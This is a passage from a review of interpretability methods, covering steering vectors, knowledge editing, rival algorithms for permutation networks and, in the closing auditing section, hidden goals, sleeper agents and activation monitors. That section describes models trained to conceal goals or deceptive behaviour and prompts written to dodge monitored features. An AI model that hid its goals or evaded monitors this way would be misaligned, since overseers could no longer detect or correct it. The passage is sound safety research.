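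They also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. Separate classifiers scored the resulting text for the trait. They compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted the vectors as equivalent if the absolute value of d was below 0.2.

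In the main test, they added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to v and steered the model on 100 new prompts. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. In a larger run with 50 random vectors, the average was below 0.2 in seven of the ten cases and 0.29 in the worst. They also compared v with the first principal component. The cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was never larger than about 0.25. They conclude that steering works but doesn't show which direction represents the trait.

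### Problems with that evidence

The conclusion is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish it as firmly as it claims. Its definition of equivalence requires two vectors to produce the same output on every prompt, but the proof finds a null direction for only one Jacobian. That direction meets the definition only if all prompts share it. An appendix gives an example in which the same 139 dimensions affect the output on every prompt and the rest have no effect, but this is an assumption, and prompts A and B above violate it. Even a single prompt's Jacobian need not have a null direction. It has tens of thousands of rows, one for each item in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so its shape doesn't force any direction to have zero effect.

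To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen, and treated all other directions as having no effect on the output. But 200 activation vectors can vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the network does with them, and a direction in which activations never vary can still affect the output, as the dormant value in the subspace-patching dispute shows. They acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian.

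The perturbations in the main test may have been small relative to v. They had length 1, while v was not rescaled after averaging. If v had length 10, the perturbed vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with v, and we would expect it to have nearly the same effect.

One of the paper's experiments avoids this problem by using random vectors with the same length as v. It measures how far the model's next-word scores are from its scores when steered with v. The table shows four of the experiment's ten cases.

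| Model and trait | Without steering | With v plus an orthogonal vector | With a random vector instead of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

If the orthogonal vector lay in the null space, the middle column would be close to zero. Instead, for truthfulness in Qwen, adding the perturbation changes the steered output more than removing the steering does.

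Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the middle column is smaller than the last one in all ten cases, by 27% to 53%. This would happen even without a null space. The perturbed output differs from the steered one only by the effect of one random vector. The output in the last column differs from the steered one by two effects, since it includes the random vector's effect and lacks that of v. If the two effects are at right angles, then by Pythagoras' theorem the last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. For Llama and formality this predicts 135.4, against a measured 136.6, and the prediction is within about 7% of the measured value in nine of the ten cases.

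The comparison with the first principal component has a different weakness. The most striking pair, for sentiment in Llama, has a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. The two vectors led to similar scores, but this would also happen if neither steered the model much. The paper's other results suggest that explanation. If orthogonal components make little difference and the vectors are equally long, the second vector should push sentiment in the opposite direction at about half the strength of the first, so their effects could be similar only if both were close to zero. This isn't proof, because the orthogonal component here isn't random, but including the unsteered model in the comparison would have settled the question.

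For truthfulness and agreeableness, the paper reports a Cohen's d of about 0.7 on prompts from its original distribution, which is far above its threshold. It attributes these high values to classifier scores that vary more for these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would normally make it smaller.

The experiments support the claim that many changes to a steering vector hardly alter one classifier's score for one trait. This is weaker than claiming that the outputs are the same, but it is enough to reject the inference from "this vector makes the model sound honest" to "this vector is the model's representation of honesty".

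An early version of this work, the workshop abstract *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, claimed that identifiability can be recovered under structural assumptions such as statistical independence or sparsity, or by validating vectors in several environments. The later version did not test whether such constraints help, and it reports that the equivalence persisted when the topic or genre of the prompts changed.

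### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Whether two vectors are equivalent also depends on what the user does with them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that only repeats the concept scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. They scored detection by the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

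| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means and the linear classifier detect concepts equally well, but difference in means steers more than twice as well. To see how this can happen, suppose two activations always equal the strength of a concept, but the later layers use only the first. A classifier can use either activation, or any mixture of them, and be right every time, but steering along the second has no effect. The detection data don't determine which activation to steer, just as the table with x1 = x2 didn't determine the regression coefficients.

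The scores also make weak steering a more likely reason that difference in means and the first principal component were equivalent in the previous experiment. AxBench used other models and concepts, but both methods scored far below prompting there.

Steering harder doesn't help. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the model followed instructions less well with every method, and in the earlier layers even the concept score eventually fell.

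The low score for SAE features is partly due to their labels, which came from an automated process that tends to describe features by single words, as Wu and colleagues point out. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the features whose activity best predicted a tag and whose influence on the output passed a threshold. These features steered Gemma-2-9B nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually less well than prompting.

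Some of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But easier concepts alone would not explain why SAE features nearly matched prompting in how well the answer incorporated the concept. So when steering with one feature works poorly, the researcher may have picked the wrong feature or mislabeled it, and the dictionary may still contain a good one.

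### Does the vector work on other prompts?

A steering vector can have a good average effect and still fail on some prompts. If a vector raises a score by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average effect is an increase of 1.1, but the vector does the opposite of what the user wants on 30% of prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found large differences of this sort between prompts. Some behaviours could not be steered at all. Vectors often still worked on prompts unlike the ones they came from, but for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt could make them fail.

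Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found two predictors of reliable steering. The first is agreement between the training pairs. Suppose the differences within two pairs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average, the steering vector, is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the steering vector hardly resembles either difference. The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the activations for answers that show the behaviour from those for answers that don't. A user can compute both predictors before steering the model.

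Braun also trained vectors for the same behaviours with seven different styles of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but performed about equally well on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others, so a unique vector would not have made steering reliable. Braun argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple a way to produce some behaviours, because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction.

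Some steering vectors do transfer well. In work described by the Bau Lab, Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha studied language models that predict the types of variables in computer programs. They edited each program without changing what it does, for example by renaming things, until the model predicted the wrong type. They then corrected the mistakes with steering vectors made from the original and edited programs. Vectors made from Python programs also corrected mistakes in TypeScript, and vice versa. Using such similar pairs may help, because the two versions differ in little besides what misled the model, but the main reason to trust these vectors in TypeScript is that the researchers tested them there.

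### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Unlike steering, knowledge editing permanently changes a model's weights. Many researchers reasonably expected editing to depend on localization, which means finding where a model stores a fact so that it can be edited there. They also expected a successful edit to confirm that the location was right.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model first completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They then run it again with random noise added to the words for the subject, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much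 the probability recovers. The layers that restore the most supposedly store the fact.

For editing, the experiment mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a layer chosen from the average result of causal tracing. For many of the 652 facts in the experiment, however, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor edit.

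Edits succeeded even where tracing had not located the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the success of its edit was −0.13. Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing had little left to predict, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement on average in every tested layer except the last. But the success of edits at nearly every layer makes it even harder to infer a fact's location from a successful edit.

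The researchers also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. In one, the edit had to restore the right answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar result for truthfulness. They followed an earlier study of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. That study used linear classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers, then made the model more truthful by adding a vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch first repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by the classifiers worked much better, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in them.

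But the vectors came from the same activations as the choice of heads, so heads from which a classifier predicts truthfulness poorly would also get poor vectors. To remove the chosen heads' advantage, Wang and Veitch used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Both the chosen heads and the random heads then did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights of every layer. When 24 randomly picked heads were edited one at a time, five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and a classifier could not predict truthfulness well from any of those five.

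The experiment shows that a researcher can push the model towards truthful answers by editing heads in many places, but it doesn't show that information about truth is spread evenly across the heads. Each edit adds a fixed vector through the selected heads, but its strength depends on the activations of all the heads in that layer, so an edit at a random head can use information from a neighbouring one. The heads from the earlier study did keep a slight advantage when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, but Wang and Veitch don't consider this rigorous evidence of location either.

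The result is less surprising given that all heads write to the same residual stream, so a well-chosen addition can have much the same effect whichever head makes it. Someone who wants a truthful model can therefore choose the place with the fewest side effects. But an edit that succeeds in one place is little or no evidence that the model normally does the job there. It also doesn't show that the old knowledge is gone, which matters to an auditor checking whether a developer has removed a dangerous capability.

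### What to check instead of uniqueness

A user can steer or edit a model without finding a unique vector or location, but they need evidence about how the change affects the prompts they care about and whether it has side effects that matter to them. The experiments above suggest comparisons that could provide this evidence.

| Compare the steered or edited model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The unchanged model, prompt by prompt | Whether the change works at all, and how often it backfires |
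| The same model on paraphrases, new topics and other system prompts | Whether the effect depends on the wording of the test |
| The model with a random vector of the same length | Whether any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| The unchanged model on unrelated tasks | What else the change affects |
| A model that a prompt asks for the same behaviour | Whether steering is worth the trouble |

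Hase and colleagues evaluate edits with three scores, which cover some of this. Suppose an edit is supposed to make a model say that Paris is in Italy. The rewrite score measures the gain in the probability of "Italy" after "Paris is located in", as a share of the largest possible gain. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.97, the score is 0.96/0.99, or 0.97. The paraphrase score does the same for "Paris is situated in". The neighbourhood score measures whether the answer for Marseille, which is also in France, stays the same. An edit with a high rewrite score and a low neighbourhood score has made the intended change but has also changed answers about other places in France.

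A user can check the tests by comparing rival vectors made from different training prompts. After confirming that two or three vectors do equally well on the test prompts, the user runs them all on a large batch of new prompts, which don't have to be labelled in advance. Where the vectors lead to different behaviour, as on prompt B, the tests did not determine what steering would do, so those prompts are worth inspecting by hand. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the vectors may share a flaw.

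The number of prompts matters too, especially if failures are rare but serious. If a user checks 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. After only 30 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be nearly 10%. Both figures apply only to the kind of conversations the user sampled, so a new use or a new version of the model requires a new sample.

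## Scientific understanding with rival explanations

Someone who steers a model can stop after checking that the steering works. A scientist usually wants to claim more, for example that the network runs a certain algorithm or that two networks work alike. Only some of these claims still hold when a rival explanation is found. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, Tyler McCormick (2026) gives the example of the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul surroundings did predict disease, and sanitation often improved health. Both findings still held when the theory lost its appeal, after new evidence separated exposure to microbes from exposure to foul air.

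Two teams likewise proposed different algorithms for how the same kind of small network combines permutations, and a third team then worked out what each had got right.

### Two algorithms for combining permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a reordering of five cards in a row. Doing one permutation after another gives a third permutation, and any permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call a system of operations that can be combined and undone in this way a group, and they call combining two operations multiplication. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. The networks receive a pair and have to output the product.

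The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on one permutation to a number that depends on the other, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score of each of the 120 possible answers is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant for that answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and the hidden neurons multiply them. The last layer then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, this last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the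 largest possible trace.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the networks collect yes-or-no facts about the result. The proposed algorithm uses cosets, sets of permutations that have something in common. One coset contains all permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

To see how a neuron can test for this coset, suppose the first permutation moves the card in place 5 to place p, and the second moves the card in place q to place 1. Together they move the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to p = 1 to 5, and the same numbers with opposite signs to q = 1 to 5. The two numbers for a given p and q add up to 2(p − q), which is 0 only if p = q. So if the neuron's output is positive, the card does not end up in place 1, and the network favours answers that put it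 elsewhere. An output of 0 is ambiguous, because it also occurs when p is smaller than q. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting place and final place hold is enough to determine the permutation.

### The evidence for each algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network for five cards in detail. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. One represents each permutation as a four-by-four matrix, and the other only records whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. They could also recover the product of the input matrices from the hidden activations. When they removed the part of the activations that carries the four-by-four product, the network's loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

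Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the same task. In nearly all neurons, the number for an input was almost the same for every permutation in a coset. Removing the neurons without this property did not change the accuracy of 126 of the networks. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the even-or-odd representation. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits an explanation based on cosets equally well.

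The output scores show how this can happen. For the four-by-four matrices, the trace is one less than the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. That number of cards is also how many of the 25 cosets contain both permutations.

| Candidate answer | Cosets shared with the right answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 5 | 4 |
| Two cards swapped | 3 | 2 |
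| Three cards rotated | 2 | 1 |
| Every card in the wrong place | 0 | −1 |

A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts shared cosets would rank all candidates in the same order, so a correlation between output scores and traces cannot distinguish the two networks.

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset algorithm by intervening on their networks, and every result agreed with it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later tried the same interventions on 128 networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that the algorithm could use. The table compares the accuracies.

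| Intervention | Permutations of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the absolute value of the sum | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that the matrix algorithm does not predict, and counted it as evidence for the coset algorithm. But the networks for addition, which can't be using cosets, have the property too. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the coset algorithm, although failing them could have refuted it.

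### How a third explanation joined the two

Wu and colleagues trained 100 new networks on five cards. All the networks had the patterns that the earlier papers had found in individual neurons, but neither pattern explained how the neurons together produce the right answer.

The coset algorithm doesn't explain why each neuron's five numbers add up to about zero in trained networks. If we add 1 to each of the five numbers for p and subtract 1 from each of those for q, the numbers are still constant on cosets, and every sum of a number for p and a number for q stays the same. The five numbers must add up to zero, however, if they come from the four-by-four matrices. The matrix algorithm leaves unexplained how neurons that only add and cut off negative values could multiply matrices.

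Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. For the four-by-four matrices, there are five, evenly spaced, and each matrix moves them as its permutation moves the cards. A neuron's number for an input depends on where the permutation sends one of these vectors, so it is the same for all permutations in a coset. This number is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues proved that an input weight with both patterns must have this structure.

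How the neurons cooperate still needs explaining. The simplest version has 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting and final places, and they all use the same five numbers. Each neuron penalises the candidates that would move a card from the neuron's starting place to its final place. The penalty is the number for p minus the number for q, if that is positive.

The right answer has p = q for every card, so it receives no penalty. In a wrong answer, q takes the same five values as p but in a different order, so the five differences add up to zero without all being zero. At least one difference is therefore positive, and the answer loses points. For example, if a candidate swaps places 2 and 4, whose numbers are −2 and 2, the differences are −4 and 4 and the penalty is 4.

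By this account, the penalty for confusing places 1 and 5 would be 8, while the trace is the same for any two swapped cards, so the two accounts make different predictions about wrong answers. This may be part of why traces left 15% of the variance unexplained, although a real network combines several circuits, which could even out the differences.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof, a program that uses the explanation and the network's weights to compute an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and finds the gap between the right answer's score and the highest-scoring wrong answer's. It then counts the inputs on which the real network is close enough to the idealised one that the right answer must still score highest. A false explanation can't produce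 a false guarantee, because the program checks it against the weights. If the explanation is good, the program should be faster than trying every input. Here the penalties depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, so the gap is the same for all 14,400 pairs and the program computes it only once.

The program ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and in many of these the neurons did not share one list of numbers or some of the 25 combinations were missing. A similar program based on the coset algorithm guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this doesn't refute the coset algorithm, since someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

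*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from misspecification, where even the best explanation under consideration fits poorly. Much of the dispute over permutations came from misspecification, although it looked like non-identifiability. Both algorithms passed the tests because these did not require a complete account of the neurons. A closer study of the weights then led to an explanation that neither team had considered.

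### Which claims survive a rival

A single rival explanation that fits equally well undermines a claim to have found *the* algorithm, because that claim requires ruling out all the others. A rival circuit does not undermine a claim that some circuit is sufficient. That claim requires only one example, and the rival is a second one. Whether a rival undermines other claims depends on its content.

| Claim | Effect of an equally good rival | Example from the permutation networks |
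|---|---|---|
| This is the algorithm | Undermines it | "The network multiplies matrices" |
| This part computes that | Undermines it if the rival gives the part another job | "The hidden neurons compute the product matrix" |
| Two models work alike | Undermines it if the rival fits only one of them | "All these networks use the same algorithm" |
| Some small circuit is sufficient | None | "The neurons that respond to cosets are enough for high accuracy" |
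| Every explanation that fits includes this step | None, if the rival includes the step too | "The network tracks whether the number of swaps is even or odd" |

Measurements also remain valid when there is a rival explanation. The neurons' values are nearly constant on cosets whether or not the network uses a coset algorithm. The rival casts doubt on the inference from "this part carries the information" to "this part computes it for that purpose".

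The claim that a circuit is sufficient is safe but establishes little. Small sufficient circuits are common, as the searches of GPT-2 showed. A scientist who reports one should therefore also report how small it is, what happened to the rest of the network during the test, and whether a network with random weights would also contain one.

The claim about a shared step is more informative about the mechanism. All three accounts of the permutation networks include neurons that compute whether the result takes an even or odd number of swaps, and Stander and colleagues found such neurons in every network they trained. But the claim covers only the explanations proposed so far, so a new rival without the step would undermine it.

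Chughtai and colleagues studied networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all of them use the matrix algorithm, although networks with different random starting weights learned different representations. They called this weak universality. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same features and circuits. The differences between networks are well supported, but the common algorithm is less certain, because the evidence for it did not rule out cosets and because Wu and colleagues could fully explain only about half of their networks, even for a single group and design. The networks trained on five cards do clearly share the two patterns in their neurons.

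### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When two explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler or more general one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with the dispute over permutation networks and ask which of these preferences are justified. They call a property an explanatory virtue if it reliably indicates that an explanation is true. They draw their list of virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define each one formally. In the table, E is the explanation and P(x given E) is the probability it assigns to the data x.

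| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the data available when someone proposed it | P(x given E) |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions | The average of log P(x given E) over possible data |
| Co-explanation | It connects observations as well as predicting each one | log P(x given E) − Σ log P(xᵢ given E) |
| Unification | It would connect observations across the possible data | The average of co-explanation over possible data |
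| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when proposing it | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | It contains few entities, or has a short description or program | A count or a length |
| Being hard to vary | No small change improves it | E is a local maximum of log P(x given E) − complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks | No number, only yes or no |

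Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose two coins both land heads. If someone glued them together, the probability of two heads is 1/2, and so is the probability of each head on its own, so the co-explanation is log(1/2) − log(1/4), or log 2. If the coins are independent, the probability of two heads is 1/4 and the co-explanation is 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be consistent, falsifiable and causal. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations that qualify.

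These virtues describe some of the third explanation's advantages well. The coset algorithm is easy to vary, because adding 1 to a neuron's numbers for one input and subtracting 1 from those for the other doesn't change its predictions. The third explanation leaves much less freedom in choosing these numbers. It also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first representation's matrices shuffle a set of five vectors, while the second's need a set of at least ten, so complete circuits for them need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. This counts towards unification more than fruitfulness, because the frequencies were already known.

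Simplicity is harder to apply because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the permutation networks to favour representations with small matrices, but the networks often learned ones with larger matrices. The size of the set of vectors better predicts which representations they learn. A bias towards simple explanations leads to the truth only if training favours the same kind of simplicity, and researchers can find out which kind that is only by studying trained networks.

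Even a fixed measure may leave several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled one out in their small networks. Neither can do so in symmetrical cases, such as the system in which nodes A and B each copy the input. Any virtue that depends only on fit and length must be the same for the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone. Both circuits are also hard to vary, since removing the node ruins the fit and adding the other node makes the explanation longer without improving the fit.

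If the data contain no interventions, ranking the circuits by simplicity puts the one with both nodes below the other two, even though only that circuit is a complete account. Explanatory virtues such as simplicity are therefore more useful for deciding which explanation to test first than for choosing among explanations that have passed the same tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the proofs take many of the virtues into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper that applied compact proofs to permutations, so this isn't an independent endorsement. But the method has an advantage over judging simplicity by eye, because an explanation has to shorten the proof while still giving a high guarantee, and being brief doesn't help a vague explanation do that.

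### Comparing models without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is, so they don't have to choose an explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

In practice, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the behaviour being studied. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be the more similar one only about half of the time. If w is the share of comparisons in which it is,

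congruity = 1 − |2w − 1|.

Congruity is 1 if w is 0.5, 0.5 if w is 0.75, and 0 if a model always resembles its own variant more.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The transformers decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and the other two count to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each algorithm with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The 0.43 seems to include comparisons of each algorithm with itself, so the average between different sorting algorithms may be lower. Still,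 the gap is large, and differences in accuracy cannot explain it.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier circuit studies had found the same circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The congruity scores matched these findings, averaging 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, scored higher than expected, and the researchers do not know why.

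This is encouraging, but the comparison is less conclusive than the one with hand-built models. The two families also differ in their training data and design, either of which could make their activations less similar. Sun and Toneva also relied on the earlier studies to make the variants, by changing components outside the published circuits. If a model has several sufficient circuits, some of those components may matter. The congruity scores should also be compared with a baseline, because GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting algorithms.

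### Alike at what level of detail?

Two sorting algorithms may count as the same when described as "sort the list, then compare it", but as different when the description includes whether they sort upwards or downwards. Sun and Toneva therefore hold that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that equivalence is not well defined without one.

At the finest level of detail, the interpretation is the network itself with all its weights, so no other network shares it. At the coarsest, it is a single step from input to output, and every network with the right outputs shares it if researchers may match this step to a network in any way they like. A useful level must lie between these, and the choice depends on what the scientist wants to compare. For example, the permutation networks are alike in whether their neurons respond to cosets but differ in which representations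 they learned.

Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of variants because single circuits can differ in trivial ways. For example, rotating the activations at one step of a computation and undoing the rotation at the next gives a different circuit that is just as faithful. When activations are similar, their theory guarantees only that two interpretations are close to within a margin, which grows with how much networks that share an interpretation can differ. At a coarse level, such networks can differ a lot, so the guarantee is weak.

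Someone can know that two models work alike without understanding either of them. A network and an exact copy share every interpretation, but someone who knows only that they are copies knows nothing about how they compute. In terms of van Fraassen's why-questions, knowing that two models are equivalent helps answer "Why do these two models behave alike?" but not "Why did the model choose Mary?"

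Equivalence between two models can still save work. Sun and Toneva suggest that, for the sentences about Mary and John, researchers could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B, which is more than ten times larger. They would then only have to show that their findings in the small model are visible at the level of abstraction at which the two models are equivalent. But equivalence doesn't reduce the number of explanations. If three incompatible explanations fit the small model equally well, researchers who move to the large model will probably still have all three.

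## Auditing a model with non-unique explanations

An audit checks an AI model for problems such as hidden goals or dangerous knowledge, usually to help someone decide whether to release it. Audit conclusions fall into four kinds, and rival explanations affect each kind differently.

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| There is a problem | "This model has a hidden goal" | One explanation that survives checking |
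| A signal gives warning | "This feature is active when the model deceives" | Low error rates in deployment |
| Something caused an output | "This circuit made the model comply" | Rivals ruled out, or shown to name the same cause |
| A problem is absent or removed | "The model can no longer do this" | Every sufficient pathway covered |

Only a claim about a cause requires the auditor to address rival explanations directly. A claim that something is absent is usually harder to support, because it also covers pathways that nobody has found.

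### Finding a problem

Suppose one explanation attributes a model's flattery to a feature in layer 10, and a rival attributes it to attention heads in layer 14. If the auditor uses either explanation to find prompts on which the unmodified model flatters people, that confirms the problem, and the auditor doesn't have to know which explanation is right.

Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this kind of search into an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that did not know the goal audited the model to discover it. The teams used different techniques, so the researchers could compare the techniques. The exercise stood in for the task of finding a goal that a future model might acquire without anyone intending it.

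The researchers had planted the goal, so they knew the correct answer. A team could succeed even if its account of how the network stores the goal was one of many that fit. The main doubt about such exercises is whether a planted goal is as hard to find as one that arises on its own.

It is less clear how much auditors gain from looking inside a model. Researchers have trained models called sleeper agents to hide deceptive behaviour from standard tests, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which the models' activations revealed this behaviour. But they also cite a study in which current tools for reading activations gave no clear advantage to automated auditors, which are language models that choose and run the tests themselves. For audits before release, Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural tests, automated auditing and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations.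 They list circuit discovery for monitoring a model in use, but not for these audits.

### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look suspicious. It might use a probe, a set of SAE features, a circuit, or a comparison with activations from normal use. If two directions in the activations predict deception equally well in deployment, the monitor can use either one, regardless of which the model itself uses.

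A monitor's error rates matter much more than whether its explanation is unique, especially when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also raises an alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Proving that the direction the monitor uses is the model's unique representation of harm would not change these numbers.

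Rival explanations matter when the inputs change. A feature may stop tracking deception on a new kind of conversation, and Barez and colleagues warn that a monitor relying on it then fails silently. Attackers who know which features the monitor uses may also write prompts that avoid activating them. As with rival steering vectors, the cases where two monitors disagree are worth checking by hand, but the developer still has to measure both monitors on live data.

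### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The other two kinds of claim often rest on ablation, which can mislead because the rest of the network may compensate. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads, called name movers, write the right name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped this circuit, found that removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, made up for the loss.

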